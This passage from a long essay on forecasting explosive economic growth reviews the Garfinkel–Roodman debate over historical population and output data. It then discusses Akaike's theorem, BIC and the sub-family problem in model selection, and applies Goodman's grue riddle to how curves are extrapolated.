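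In Roodman's table, population grew by about 0.14% a year between 1000 and 200 BCE, 0.04% over the next eleven centuries, and 0.10% between 900 and 1500 CE. Noise might explain the drop and partial recovery, but the figures do not show a steady rise in the growth rate.

Including the industrial period makes B positive but does not distinguish between the two explanations. As Garfinkel points out, if there had been no growth before 1700 and a steady 2% a year afterward, the same regression would give a B significantly above zero. Kremer's estimate of about 1 over the full record is therefore weak evidence of a long acceleration.

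Garfinkel also examined archaeological data that do not depend on the atlas. Archaeologists radiocarbon-date human remains, charcoal and other deposits, and use the number from each period as a rough measure of how many people lived then. Most graphs of these data show a large, concentrated surge, which researchers often attribute to intensive agriculture. Many then show a flat or declining population. During the surges, population grew at about the rate that standard estimates give for 1 to 1500 CE. This pattern looks more like separate episodes of growth than continuous acceleration, but Garfinkel relied on published graphs and summary statistics and did not fit the data himself. He thought there was about a one-in-three chance that such data are almost useless for choosing between the two explanations.

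Genetic data proved even less useful. A commenter pointed out that these data measure effective population size, which can fall sharply while the actual population grows, for instance when one tribe wipes out another. Garfinkel agreed that they probably provide little evidence about actual population growth.

He therefore bases his preference for a one-off break partly on other historical evidence. The industrial revolution began in Britain, while China, with about thirty times as many people, made little technological progress. That is hard to explain if population size was the main driver of innovation. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, replied that in a model as noisy as Roodman's, a lead of a few centuries could easily be chance.

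### The exchange over what the data rule out

Roodman replied that the essay should have tested whether B exceeds zero, not whether it equals 1. Garfinkel had switched between these two definitions of hyperbolic growth, and Roodman worried that readers would mistake a rejection of B = 1 for a rejection of accelerating growth in general. Garfinkel accepted the criticism. He had first tested B = 1 and only partly revised the essay. He kept the stricter definition for the radiocarbon graphs because the difference between exponents of 0 and 1 was large enough to look for in them.

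Under the broader definition, Garfinkel's regression is much weaker evidence against the hyperbolic view. His interval of −0.2 to 0.5 excludes Kremer's strict proportion, but it includes zero and extends almost to the 0.56 that Roodman estimated for population over the whole record. We therefore can't tell from the older data whether growth was accelerating.

Roodman's complaint about unspecified errors also applied to the hypothesis that growth "tended to be roughly proportional" to output. Garfinkel then proposed a more precise standard, that with accurate population data from 5000 BCE to 1700 CE and a plausible model of noise, B should not be significantly below 0.5. He conceded that he had used ordinary normal errors and that Roodman's method might give a different answer. But because the data were so poor, he would put little weight on a result that depended on the choice of error model.

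Garfinkel and Roodman disagreed partly because they had different aims. Garfinkel mainly wanted to test Kremer's explanation of the industrial revolution, which depends almost entirely on the premodern record. Roodman wanted a base rate for forecasting, which is a reason to use all the data. They disagreed less about the history than their conclusions suggest. Roodman allowed that growth may have accelerated in episodes, perhaps all of them now past, and said the radiocarbon evidence was his favorite part of the essay.

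Christiano agreed that the figures for 1 to 1500 CE are too uncertain to show acceleration, since an error by a factor of 1.5 in the population of year 1 could account for it. In Roodman's table, population grows by 0.037% a year between 10,000 BCE and 1 CE and by 0.064% a year over the next fifteen centuries. If the population in year 1 was 252 million instead of 168 million, the rates become 0.041% and 0.037%, and the acceleration disappears. This change is well within HYDE's uncertainty range of 75% for that date.

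Christiano still favored continuous acceleration. He argued that discarding the doubtful figures also removes one of the main pieces of evidence against it, and that a series of exponential phases has more parameters and fits the period since 1500 badly. Garfinkel answered that a transition lasting several centuries need not look like a sum of exponentials, and that American crops such as potatoes and maize gave the Old World's population a one-time boost after 1500. This answer makes the hypothesis of a single break in growth harder to refute but also harder to test, because the transition could then take almost any shape.

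### What Roodman's sensitivity checks test

When Roodman scaled the whole series down and then up, the median explosion year stayed between 2043 and 2050. He based the scaling on HYDE's uncertainty ranges, so the upward version multiplies output by about 2.7 in 10,000 BCE, 2.1 in year 1, 1.3 in 1700 and 1.05 in 1900.

This is a reasonable test of whether scholars have consistently overestimated or underestimated the distant past. But it moves every figure in the same direction and neighboring figures by similar proportions, and average growth between 10,000 BCE and year 1 changes by only about 6%. Christiano identified a different problem, that the figure for one date could be wrong relative to those on either side. The scaling also leaves the interpolated stretches in place. A more demanding check would vary each original estimate separately, recalculate every figure that depends on it,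 and refit the curve. Another would drop the imputed entries.

Replacing Roodman's series with De Long's is a better test of the income assumptions. When both series end in 2000, the switch lowers B from 0.595 to 0.517 and moves the median explosion year from 2031 to 2022. B is therefore positive under two different ways of filling in income. But De Long's series relies on Kremer's population figures, so the comparison does not test the atlas. Both fits also include the industrial period, which would make B positive even if the growth rate had jumped only once.

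The stability of the forecast date is weak evidence about the quality of the ancient figures, because the date depends much more on recent output, as the larger shift from ending the series in 2000 shows. When Roodman refitted the model for each date using only earlier data, the estimation often failed to converge for the earliest dates and became stable only around 1500.

### Newer reconstructions

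Economic historians have since improved the income estimates, mainly for the last few centuries and for particular countries. *Maddison-style estimates of the evolution of the world economy* (Bolt and van Zanden, 2025) presents the 2023 update of the Maddison Project, which continues Maddison's work. It compares three benchmarks, the reference points used to convert countries' incomes to a common scale. The choice of benchmark adds further uncertainty to any world total, because it affects historical incomes even when the records for each country stay the same.

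The Maddison Project update includes income estimates for 13 countries that go back to centuries before the industrial revolution. According to *The Maddison Project* (2024), an announcement from GGDC, the Groningen research center that publishes the data, there were pockets of growth before 1820, but the world economy began to accelerate only afterward. This is evidence for a late break in income per person, but weaker evidence about total output, which also depends on population. In Roodman's series, output growth rises from 0.19% a year between 1500 and 1700 to 0.52% between 1700 and 1820, mostly because population grew faster.

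*Augmenting the availability of historical GDP per capita estimates through machine learning* tries to fill gaps in the historical record. According to the paper, the Maddison data cover only 11 European countries for 1750 and five countries or regions for the 1300s. Its method produces estimates for dozens of countries and regions in Europe and North America over the past 700 years, more than quadrupling the number available. These could help historians compare regions, but they are a model's predictions rather than new measurements, so a curve fitted to them would face the same problem as one fitted to Roodman's interpolated incomes. The estimates also begin around 1300, more than eleven thousand years after the start of Roodman's preferred series.

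## Simplicity and predictive accuracy in Akaike's theorem

Hanson's growth phases fit the output record better than a hyperbola does, and a hyperbola fits it better than an exponential curve. Families of curves with more adjustable parameters nearly always fit better, so anyone comparing these curves needs to know how much of the improvement to discount. Forster and Sober argue in *How to Tell When Simpler, More Unified, or Less Ad Hoc Theories* that Akaike's theorem gives the answer, at least when the goal is to predict new data.

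### Why a close fit overstates accuracy

Their argument starts by assuming that each observation is the sum of a signal, the value the underlying pattern would produce on its own, and noise. A curve that passes exactly through every noisy point is almost certainly false. It also predicts badly, because its bends follow the noise in the old observations, and the next observations will have different noise.

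Forster and Sober therefore judge a family of curves by its predictive accuracy. Imagine drawing one data set, finding the member of the family that fits it best, and then measuring how well that curve predicts a second data set from the same process. Predictive accuracy is the average result over many such pairs. The measure of fit is the log-likelihood, which is the logarithm of the probability that a curve, together with an assumption about noise, gives to the data. In slightly simplified notation, Fatollahi and Alishahi (2022), in *Simplicity and the Sub-Family Problem for Model Selection*, define the predictive accuracy of a family F as:

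A(F) = average of log p(new data | L(F))

L(F) is the member of F that best fits the old data, and the average runs over all the old and new data sets the process could produce.

Nobody can calculate this average without already knowing the process. Estimating it from the fit to the existing data gives too optimistic a result because, as Fatollahi and Alishahi explain, this uses the same data twice, once to choose the curve and once to evaluate it. The more adjustable parameters a family has, the more this double use can inflate the fit.

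A simple example shows the size of this bias. Suppose the true relation is a straight line, and there are 25 observations whose noise follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with variance 1. The squared errors of the true line then add up to 25 on average. The best-fitting line has two parameters, and adjusting each one to fit the data lowers this average by 1, to 23. But each adjustment also moves the line slightly away from the truth, so its average sum of squared errors on 25 new observations at the same points is 27. For the best-fitting parabola, which has three parameters, the two averages are 22 and 28, so it fits the old data better than the line but the new data worse. In both cases, the two averages differ by twice the number of parameters.

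Akaike showed that the gap has this size much more generally, even when no member of the family is true. An approximately unbiased estimate of predictive accuracy is:

estimated predictive accuracy = (log-likelihood of L(F) − k) / N

Here k is the number of adjustable parameters and N is the number of observations, so the result is accuracy per observation. The errors of an unbiased estimate average to zero over many data sets. Statisticians usually write the Akaike information criterion (AIC) as −2 × log-likelihood + 2k. This ranks the families in the same order, but lower scores are better.

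Akaike's theorem gives a reason for measuring simplicity by counting parameters. In *What is the Problem of Simplicity?*, Sober (2002) points out that a theory can be called simple because it has few adjustable parameters or because it makes few assumptions, and that these two senses can conflict. A straight line is a parabola with the extra assumption that the squared term is zero, so it has fewer parameters but makes more assumptions. Only the parameters matter for Akaike's purpose, because their number determines how much a model's fit to the data overstates its predictive accuracy. The theorem also specifies how to trade simplicity against fit, which the historian of science Thomas Kuhn had thought was a matter of taste. An extra parameter improves a model's estimated predictive accuracy only if it raises the log-likelihood by more than one unit.

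### The line, the parabola and Copernicus

With normal noise of known variance 1, the AIC score reduces to the sum of squares plus 2k, apart from a constant that is the same for every family. Suppose the best line has a sum of squares of 24 and the best parabola 22.5:

| Family | Sum of squares | k | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 24 | 2 | 28 |
| Parabola | 22.5 | 3 | 28.5 |
| Parabola, if it fits better | 21 | 3 | 27 |

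The line scores better in the first comparison because the parabola's extra parameter reduces the sum of squares by only 1.5 but adds a penalty of 2. If the parabola's sum of squares were 21, the reduction would be 3 and the parabola would score better.

The result also depends on how noisy the data are. If the variance of the noise were 4 instead of 1, each sum of squares would count for only a quarter as much. The line would then score 10 and the better-fitting parabola 11.25, so the line would now have the better score. Someone who understates the noise will therefore accept too many parameters. If the variance is unknown, it is one more number to estimate from the data.

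Forster and Sober use the theorem to explain why Copernicus's astronomy deserved to be taken seriously, although it did not fit the observations much better than Ptolemy's. In Ptolemy's system the earth stands still, and the model for each planet includes a circular motion that matches the sun's yearly cycle and that astronomers had to fit separately. In Copernicus's system the earth's motion around the sun produces all of these apparent motions, so one set of parameters replaces several. If the Copernican family has 20 fewer adjustable parameters, the Ptolemaic family scores better only if its best curve makes the observations more than e^20 (about 485 million) times as probable as the best Copernican curve does.

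This factor is less extreme than it looks, because likelihoods multiply across observations. With a thousand independent observations, an average advantage of 2% per observation would reach it. Simplicity matters less as data accumulate, because log-likelihood grows with the amount of data and the penalty does not. The example also shows why Forster and Sober connect simplicity with unification. Copernicus's theory has fewer parameters because it treats several facts as effects of one cause.

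AIC requires a fairly large sample. *Model Selection, Simplicity, and Scientific Inference* (Myrvold and Harper 2002) gives the general condition that, if someone repeated the study many times, the fitted values of the parameters would be normally distributed around their best values. Many kinds of problem approximately meet this condition as the sample grows. In small samples, the penalty of 2k is usually too low. Statisticians often add a correction of 2k(k + 1)/(N − k − 1), which is exact only for linear families with normal noise. For a family with four parameters, this adds 0.4 with 100 observations and 8 with ten.

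### The Bayesian alternative

The main rival to AIC is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which Gideon Schwarz introduced in 1978. For a family with k parameters and a data set of N observations, the two scores are:

AIC = −2 × log-likelihood + 2k

BIC = −2 × log-likelihood + k × log(N)

The logarithm of N exceeds 2 once there are eight observations, so BIC has the heavier penalty in almost every real problem. If the example above had 25 observations, BIC's penalty would be about 3.2 per parameter. The line would score 30.4 and the better-fitting parabola 30.7, so BIC would favor the line, whereas AIC favored the parabola.

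AIC and BIC have different penalties because they estimate different things. AIC estimates how well a family's best-fitting curve will predict new data. BIC approximates the average likelihood of all the curves in a family, weighted by how probable each one seemed before the data. A flexible family contains many curves that fit badly, and these lower its average. Bayesians want this average because they can combine it with the family's probability before the data to get its probability afterward.

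Forster and Sober raise a basic objection to this program. Every straight line is also a parabola whose squared term is zero. If the true curve belongs to the family of lines, it also belongs to the family of parabolas, so the family of lines can never be more probable, whatever the data are. But scientists sometimes prefer the family of lines. A Bayesian can reply by comparing lines only with parabolas whose squared term is not zero. Forster and Sober answer that this changes the subject, since the question was why anyone prefers lines to the original family of parabolas. Fatollahi and Alishahi call this a fair objection and know of no fully satisfactory response.

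The reply seems better than that when applied to growth curves. The exponential family is the hyperbolic family with B set to zero, so "growth is hyperbolic or exponential" can't be less probable than "growth is exponential". But forecasters want to know whether B is zero or positive. These possibilities exclude each other, and the data can make either one more probable.

Other Bayesian critics of Forster and Sober propose replacing AIC with minimum message length, a measure developed by Chris Wallace. It scores a hypothesis by the length of a message that first states the hypothesis and then gives the data in a code that is efficient if the hypothesis is true. A complicated hypothesis takes longer to state, and a badly fitting one makes the rest of the message longer, so the best hypothesis is the one with the shortest total message. The critics add that AIC can be statistically inconsistent,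 meaning that it may keep choosing the wrong family however much data arrive.

This criticism is correct, and the line and parabola illustrate it. If the truth is a line, the parabola's extra parameter will reduce the sum of squares by more than 2 in about 16% of data sets, and AIC will then choose the parabola. This percentage does not fall as the sample grows. BIC chooses the parabola in about 7% of data sets with 25 observations and 1% with a thousand. In a large sample the mistake has little effect on predictions, because the fitted parabola will be almost straight. It matters more to someone who wants to know which family is true.

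Every candidate curve for long-run growth is false, at least as a literal description. No economy can follow a hyperbola to infinity, and probably none has ever grown at exactly the same rate for a thousand years. Sober (2002), in *Instrumentalism, Parsimony, and the Akaike Framework*, observes that scientists often test models they already know to be false and often decline to reject them. This makes sense if the aim is predictive accuracy, since a false curve can predict well over a limited range. AIC is therefore better suited to comparing growth curves than its inconsistency suggests. However, a good AIC score is no reason to believe that a curve is true, and a forecast of explosive growth may require such a reason.

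The Bayesian approach has its own difficulty with growth curves, because it needs a prior probability for each value of the exponent B. Suppose one economist treats all values between 0 and 1 as equally probable, and another all values between 0 and 10. If the data favor values around 0.5, the hyperbolic family's average likelihood will be ten times lower for the second economist, even though both have the same data and best-fitting curve. BIC approximates the average likelihood without using the prior, so it doesn't show how much the result depends on that choice.

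### Why a good score is not enough

Myrvold and Harper accept that AIC is useful but deny that it, or any other statistical method, can be the whole of scientific inference. Someone has to choose the families of curves before AIC can score them, and Akaike's theorem doesn't provide a way to choose. If all the families are poor, the one with the best score is still poor.

They also warn against reading too much into a single score. The estimate of predictive accuracy is right on average, but it may vary from sample to sample by more than the families differ in accuracy. In the first comparison above, the line beat the parabola by half a point, which could easily be due to chance. Choosing the better score may still be the best policy over many problems, but that doesn't mean the chosen curve is close to the truth in this one.

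Their main example is Kepler's law that the time a planet takes to go around the sun is proportional to its distance raised to the power 3/2. Myrvold and Harper compare this law with a quartic curve, which has five adjustable parameters, fitted to the six planets known to Kepler. The quartic follows the measurements very closely. If all future data will come from the same six planets, it will have the higher predictive accuracy, because it comes closer to their actual values. But it is clearly less reliable for a planet at some distance between theirs. AIC can't register this weakness, because it estimates success in repetitions of the same kind of observation. (Whether future years of economic growth count as a repetition of past ones is a separate problem.)

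Myrvold and Harper think Kepler's law, unlike the quartic, has a parameter that measures a cause. Newton showed that the power 3/2 implies a force that weakens with the square of the distance from the sun. Each planet's orbit then gives a separate measurement of the strength of that force. Myrvold and Harper use each of the six orbits to calculate the acceleration that the sun would cause at seven times the earth's distance, and the results agree to within 1%. The quartic's five coefficients have no comparable support because they do not measure anything.

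The scale exponent of world output, B, does not currently meet this demanding standard. If B measured a lasting feature of the economy, separate parts of the record should give similar values for it. But Garfinkel could not tell from population figures before 1700 whether B was above zero, so the evidence for a stable B is far from the agreement found among the planets.

### Fixing the parameters after the fit

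Forster and Sober raised the sub-family problem as an objection to their own account. In the first comparison above, the best parabola had a sum of squares of 22.5 and its family scored 28.5. We can treat that one fitted parabola as a family with a single member. Its three parameters then have fixed values, so it has no adjustable parameters and no penalty, and its score of 22.5 easily beats the line's. The same can be done with any curve, however complicated. Anyone who allows this will always choose the closest fit, and the penalty for complexity will have no effect.

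In Akaike's formula, k is the number of parameters still free in the family. Here k is zero, even though three parameters were adjusted, so one can't object that those three should count. Forster and Sober therefore need to explain why the theorem doesn't support the trick, since it seems to guarantee an unbiased score.

Forster and Sober begin their answer with an example, which Fatollahi and Alishahi quote. Someone weighs an object on a kitchen scale, then tosses a coin and adds 10 kg for heads or subtracts 10 kg for tails. The result is still unbiased, because the additions and subtractions cancel over many tosses. But if the scale showed 7 kg and the coin landed heads, we know that 17 kg is too high. Forster and Sober call such an estimate epistemically biased, because the procedure is right on average but we know something about this case that tells us the direction of the error.

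They then use what they call the Error Theorem, which divides the error in an AIC estimate into three parts:

error = residual fitting error + common error + sub-family error

Only the sub-family error is a problem here. We can picture curves as points in a space where those closer to the truth predict better. One arrow runs from the truth to the curve that best fits the data out of all those under consideration, and another runs from the truth to the most accurate member of the family under test. The sub-family error is the product of the arrows' lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. If the family was chosen in advance, noise is as likely to push the first arrow one way as the other, so the error averages zero. But if the family's only member is the best-fitting curve, both arrows end at the same point. The cosine is then 1 and the error is large and positive, so we know the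 score is too good.

Fatollahi and Alishahi think this argument proves too much. Suppose a theory had predicted one exact cubic curve, with no free parameters, before anyone collected the data, and that curve turned out to be the best-fitting cubic. The arrows again end at the same point, so the geometric argument seems to count against this family too. But such a successful prediction is excellent evidence for the theory.

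They say the difference lies in what the researcher would have done with other data. The theorist would have tested the same cubic whatever the observations were. The person using the trick would have built a different family to suit each data set, so the whole procedure has to be assessed. The scores it produces are biased, even though the score of any one fixed curve is not. Akaike's theorem does not cover the procedure, because the theorem assumes the families do not depend on the data.

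They measured the bias by simulation. They generated ten million data sets, each with 100 observations scattered around a fifth-degree curve, and built a one-member family from the best-fitting cubic for each. The average sub-family error was 3.9991 on the log-likelihood scale, where the penalty is one unit per parameter. A cubic has four parameters, so the error almost exactly equals the penalty that the one-member family avoids. They also tested a fixed cubic close to the true curve, using only data sets where it happened to be close to the best fit. Its average advantage over the full cubic family was 3.2 units, of which error accounted for only 0.43.

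Fatollahi and Alishahi conclude that balancing fit against simplicity is reliable only if there is a reason, independent of the current data, for considering each family. They call this the Independent Motivation Requirement. Under this requirement, fixing a parameter is legitimate if there are grounds for its value apart from the data the curve has to fit. They accept that a curve's history doesn't affect how well it will predict, but it does affect how strong the score is as evidence of that accuracy.

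A researcher can break the requirement without building a curve from the data, by testing too many families. Each score depends partly on chance, so the best score probably overstates its family's accuracy. If ten equally accurate families have independent scores with normal errors, the best score will be too good by about 1.5 standard deviations on average. With a hundred families, this rises to 2.5. Scores for related families tend to move together, so the real figures would be lower. In the extreme case, someone enters every possible cubic as a separate one-member family. The best-fitting cubic is then chosen with no penalty, which is the sub-family problem again.

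### Counting the parameters of growth curves

The growth curves in the earlier comparisons have these parameters:

| Family | Numbers set by the data | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | Starting size and growth rate | 2 |
| Hyperbola | Starting size, s and B | 3 |
| Sum of exponential modes | A size and a doubling time for each mode | 2 per mode, so 8 for four modes |
| CES combination of modes | The same, plus a power for each transition | 8 for three modes |
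| Roodman's random process | s, B, δ and σ | 4 |

The first four families need one more parameter if the size of the noise is unknown. Roodman's count already includes the noise. It has no parameter for the starting size because his method predicts each figure from the one before.

The hyperbola scores much better than the exponential curve on both AIC and BIC. Roodman's likelihood-ratio statistic, which is twice the difference in log-likelihood, was between 39 and 63. His full model has two more parameters than his exponential model, s and B, which add a penalty of 4 under AIC and about 7 to 9 under BIC. These penalties are too small to change the result unless the data contain far less information than the number of observations suggests. With a tenth of the information, the smallest statistic would fall to about 4, and the two models would score about equally on AIC.

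AIC also favors Hanson's growth phases over the hyperbola, even after its penalty for extra parameters. With normal noise of unknown size, the AIC score is N × log(sum of squares / N) + 2k. Hanson had 54 observations and reported average errors of 1.8% for the sum of four exponentials and 10% for the best hyperbola. If these averages roughly reflect the ratio of the sums of squares, the closer fit of the sum of exponentials lowers its score by about 185 points, while its five extra parameters raise it by only 10. Under BIC, they would raise it by about 20. The number of visible parameters is therefore a weak objection to Hanson's models.

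A better objection is that a curve can fit the data much more closely than the data can match actual output. Roodman put the uncertainty in the oldest output figures at a factor of about 2.7, so a curve that fits them to within 2% does exactly this. Scholars filled many gaps with smooth interpolations, and a smooth curve with eight parameters can reproduce these along with any real pattern. This is an unusual kind of overfitting, because the accidental pattern comes from the scholars' assumptions and doesn't look like random scatter.

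It also means that the 54 observations are not independent. If their effective sample size is well below 54, and we use it in the small-sample version of AIC, the gain in fit from Hanson's sum of exponentials shrinks in proportion, while the penalty for its nine parameters (including the noise) rises steeply. With 20 independent observations, the gain is about 69 points and the extra penalty 25, so the sum of exponentials still scores better than the hyperbola. With 14, the gain is 48 and the extra penalty 51, so the hyperbola scores better. This calculation is rough, because the correction is exact only for linear families, but it suggests that the ranking depends on the effective sample size, which is unknown.

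Some of these parameters also do not behave as Akaike's theorem requires. If a growth mode has zero size, its doubling time can take any value without changing the curve. The same is true of B in Roodman's model when s is zero. The fitted values are then not normally distributed around a best value, so the theorem no longer justifies a penalty of one unit per parameter. This problem arises where the test matters, when someone asks whether an extra mode or any acceleration exists.

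### Parameters hidden from the count

The simplest way to hide a parameter is to fix it after fitting. A forecaster might estimate B at 0.55 from the output record and then present a "two-parameter law" in which growth rises with the 0.55 power of output. The score would improve by 2 without justification. Kremer's theory, however, gave a reason for setting B to 1, and a curve with B fixed on those grounds does have one parameter fewer. When he proposed the theory, economists already knew that population growth had accelerated, so the reason was not wholly independent of the record. But Fatollahi and Alishahi hold that using data to build a theory weakens the support those data give it and does not eliminate that support.

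Choosing the form of the curve after seeing the data has a similar effect but is harder to count. Hanson replaced a sum of exponentials with the CES formula because the sum did not suit the transition from farming to industry. Both versions have eight parameters, so the change does not raise the official count. Hanson had some independent reason for the change, since economists had long used the CES formula to combine inputs to production. But they had not used it to join whole eras of history, and Hanson adopted it in response to the historical record itself.

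AIC can compare families only on the same data, because log-likelihoods for different sets of observations are not comparable. A researcher therefore can't use it to choose between a fit that begins in 10,000 BCE and one that begins in 1 million BCE. Someone who tried several start dates and kept the one with the neatest curve would in effect be treating the date as an adjustable parameter. Roodman's reason for preferring 10,000 BCE, that language had changed how technology spreads, does not depend on the fit. He also published results for both dates, and the choice changes his preferred median explosion year by six years. Switching from annual to decade figures changes it by 19 or 26 years, depending on the start date, and he made that switch partly because of how the annual data behave.

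Each break in a curve also adds parameters. *Additive Growth* (Philippon 2023) argues that total factor productivity, the part of output that the amounts of labor and capital do not explain, has risen over the long run along a series of straight lines, with the yearly increase getting larger around 1650, 1830 and 1930. Four straight segments joined end to end need a starting level, four slopes and three dates, which makes eight parameters. Someone who read the dates off a graph and counted only the level and the slopes would report five. Even a count of eight probably penalizes the curve too little, because searching over many possible dates improves the fit by chance more than adjusting an ordinary parameter does.

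Choosing a functional form within a single segment involves no such trade-off. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon 2026) compares exponential productivity growth with additive growth, in which the expected yearly increase stays the same size. The simplest version of each has two parameters, so AIC and BIC penalize them equally. Jones and colleagues report that Bayesian estimation selects additive growth across countries and periods, even when its prior probability is low.

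Additive growth is the case B = −1 in the growth equation used for output, because a constant increase is a shrinking percentage of a growing total. Model selection on productivity data therefore points to a negative exponent, while Roodman's long series for total output points to a positive one. Both results can be right, because output also grows when labor and capital do. But a researcher who chose which quantity to fit after seeing the results could get either acceleration or deceleration, and no parameter count would include that choice.

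The number of parameters in a phase model is also less clear-cut than the table suggests. Hanson's eight parameters describe particular phases, but a model could instead describe how phases arise. It might use one parameter for how long a phase typically lasts, two for the range of speed-ups between phases, one for the noise and one for how smooth the transitions are. That makes five parameters however many phases history contains, one more than Roodman's process has. A phase model can therefore have five parameters or eight, and a model with a single accelerating curve can have three or four, depending on how it is formulated.

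These hidden choices are unusually hard to avoid in the study of long-run growth. A laboratory scientist who suspects that a curve was tailored to the data can run the experiment again, but there is only one economic history, and everyone who proposes a curve for it already knows its general shape. Counting parameters accurately doesn't correct for that knowledge. A growth curve meets the Independent Motivation Requirement only if there is a reason to consider it, other than its fit, that would still hold if the record looked different.

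## Goodman's problem of projectible predicates

Akaike's theorem can rank families of curves only after someone has chosen which families to compare and which quantity to plot. Both choices depend on how that person describes the record. In the 1940s and 1950s the American philosopher Nelson Goodman showed that description matters to induction, which is reasoning from observed cases to unobserved ones, even when nobody draws a curve. He called his argument the new riddle of induction.

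### Grue and green

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* introduces the riddle by contrasting two inferences. A piece of copper that conducts electricity is some evidence that all copper does, but a man in a room who is a third son is no evidence that every man in the room is. The inferences have the same form, but "all copper conducts electricity" is lawlike, which means that its instances support it and that it also covers cases that never arise, such as what would happen if a certain gold ring were copper. The claim about third sons, if true, would be true only by accident. Goodman wanted to know what makes a statement lawlike, and he showed that its logical form cannot be the answer.

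His example uses a future date t, say 1 January 2040:

x is grue = x is green and someone examines it before t, or x is blue and nobody examines it before t

Suppose that every emerald gemologists have examined so far is green. They examined all of them before t, so every one is also grue. Each observation that counts in favor of "all emeralds are green" therefore also counts in favor of "all emeralds are grue". But the two hypotheses differ about emeralds first examined after t, which are green if the first hypothesis is true and blue if the second is. Since the date and the second color were arbitrary, similar definitions could support any prediction.

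Grue emeralds do not change color. On the grue hypothesis, the emeralds that miners will first dig up after 2040 are blue already.

The usual complaint is that "grue" is an artificial word whose definition mentions a date. In 1947 the philosopher Rudolf Carnap suggested that only purely qualitative predicates, whose definitions mention no particular time or place, are projectible. Goodman answered with a companion word, "bleen", and showed that each pair of words can define the other:

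| For someone who starts with green and blue | For someone who starts with grue and bleen |
|---|---|
| Grue means green if examined before t, otherwise blue | Green means grue if examined before t, otherwise bleen |
| Bleen means blue if examined before t, otherwise green | Blue means bleen if examined before t, otherwise grue |

A person who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would find those words simple and would need a date to define "green". So whether a predicate's definition mentions a date depends on the language it is defined in. Richard Swinburne replied that we can tell whether a stone is green without knowing the date, but not whether it is grue. This is a real difference in how we apply the words, but it does not explain why unexamined stones should fit the word that is easier to apply.

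A general principle that nature is uniform does not help either. In the eighteenth century David Hume argued that nobody can show that the future will resemble the past without already assuming it. Even if we assume it, nature is uniform with respect to greenness if all emeralds are green, and with respect to grueness if they are all grue. The principle supports a prediction only when someone specifies which respects count, and Goodman's riddle is how to specify them.

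### Entrenchment and its rivals

Goodman thought that we justify rules of deduction and the inferences we accept by checking them against each other, revising either when they clash. He treated induction in the same way, so he looked for a rule that describes which predicates people properly project, rather than a proof that induction works.

Goodman's rule relies on entrenchment. A predicate is well entrenched if people have often projected it, or another predicate that applies to the same things. People have often projected "green" but almost never "grue". When two hypotheses conflict and have equally good records, the one with the better-entrenched predicates overrides the other. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Goodman called a hypothesis projectible if it meets four conditions: it has supporting instances, it has no known counterexamples, some cases remain unexamined,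 and better-entrenched rivals override every hypothesis that conflicts with it. If two conflicting hypotheses meet the first three conditions and neither is overridden, both are nonprojectible. New scientific terms can inherit entrenchment from the older terms they derive from, so the rule does not forbid every new idea.

Kahane argued early on, in *Nelson Goodman's Entrenchment Theory* (1965), that the theory does not solve the riddle. The main difficulty is that entrenchment only records which predicates people have projected. If our ancestors had projected "grue", the rule would now recommend expecting blue emeralds, though their projections have no effect on the color of a buried stone. Goodman could accept this, since he set out to describe good practice, but a forecaster also needs some reason to think that the practice will succeed. Past usage may also fail to settle which predicate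 people have been projecting, because all past uses of "green" occurred before t and are consistent with the word having meant grue all along. Saul Kripke later raised a similar doubt about whether past additions can show what someone means by "plus".

W. V. Quine proposed that projectible predicates pick out natural kinds, groups of things that are alike in ways that matter to how nature works. Emeralds, for example, owe their color to traces of chromium or vanadium, whose presence does not depend on when anyone looks. Quine thought that people have an inborn sense of which things are similar, and that natural selection favored the sense that led to successful predictions. But that selection also took place entirely before t, so creatures that sorted berries by grueness would have eaten the same berries and survived just as well. To expect our way of sorting things to keep working, we must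 already project its past success into the future, so that success alone cannot show which regularities to project.

Another approach looks at how the observed cases relate to the rest. *Goodman's Paradox* uses imaginary cases in which it is reasonable to project "grue" and unreasonable to project "green". One such case would be a bottle factory that has always used green glass, will switch to blue on 1 January 2040, and inspects every bottle on the day it makes it. Anyone who knows this should expect future bottles to be grue. With emeralds, we believe that the date of examination has nothing to do with color, so the examined stones resemble a random sample. Frank Jackson turned this into a condition in the 1970s: an examined emerald would still have been green if nobody had examined it, but it would not have been grue. The condition gives the right answer, but it relies on a belief about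 what unexamined emeralds are like. Someone who projects "grue" believes that the stone would have been blue if unexamined, and no observation before t can refute this.

Bayesians can say that the green hypothesis was more probable to begin with. Both hypotheses predict the examined emeralds equally well, so the evidence leaves their relative probability unchanged. A person who starts out thinking green a thousand times as probable as grue will still think so after a million emeralds. This makes it coherent to expect green emeralds, but the preference for green comes entirely from the prior probabilities, and nobody has found a neutral way to set them. For example, suppose someone knows only that an economy doubles every 10 to 70 years. If every doubling time is equally probable, the chance that growth exceeds 4% a year is 12.5%. But the same range means growth between 1% and 7% a year, and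 if every growth rate is equally probable, the chance is 50%.

Work on evidence in general suggests that a cleverer formula would not remove the difficulty. In *Not Enough There There*, Titelbaum extends the grue problem to any process for detecting when evidence favors one hypothesis over another. Such a process has to treat some predicates differently from others before any evidence comes in. Belot (2017), in *Curve-Fitting for Bayesians?*, shows that some methods of choosing simple curves have no equivalent within orthodox Bayesianism, so priors cannot express every preference for simple curves.

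### Straight lines on different scales

The riddle applies to curves because "carry on in the same way" is an instruction that depends on the scale of the graph. Take again the economy that had size 1 in year 0 and size 2 in year 800. Three people each plot the two points, draw a straight line through them with a ruler, and extend it to year 1600:

| What the vertical axis shows | What stays constant along the line | Size in year 1600 |
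|---|---|---|
| y | The amount added each year | 3 |
| log y | The percentage growth rate | 4 |
| 1/y | The amount by which 1/y falls each year | Infinite |

The line on the last graph is the hyperbola with B = 1. All three people continued a straight line, and none made an arithmetic error. With two observations, the choice of scale determines the whole forecast. For Roodman's exponent of 0.55, the vertical axis would need to show y to the power −0.55.

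Exponential and hyperbolic growth can also be defined in terms of each other's constants, much as green and grue can. Let g be the growth rate of an economy of size y, and h be g/y. In exponential growth, g is constant and h falls as the economy grows. In hyperbolic growth with B = 1, h is constant and g rises. An economist who had learned to think in terms of h would see hyperbolic growth as the steady case and exponential growth as a continual slowdown.

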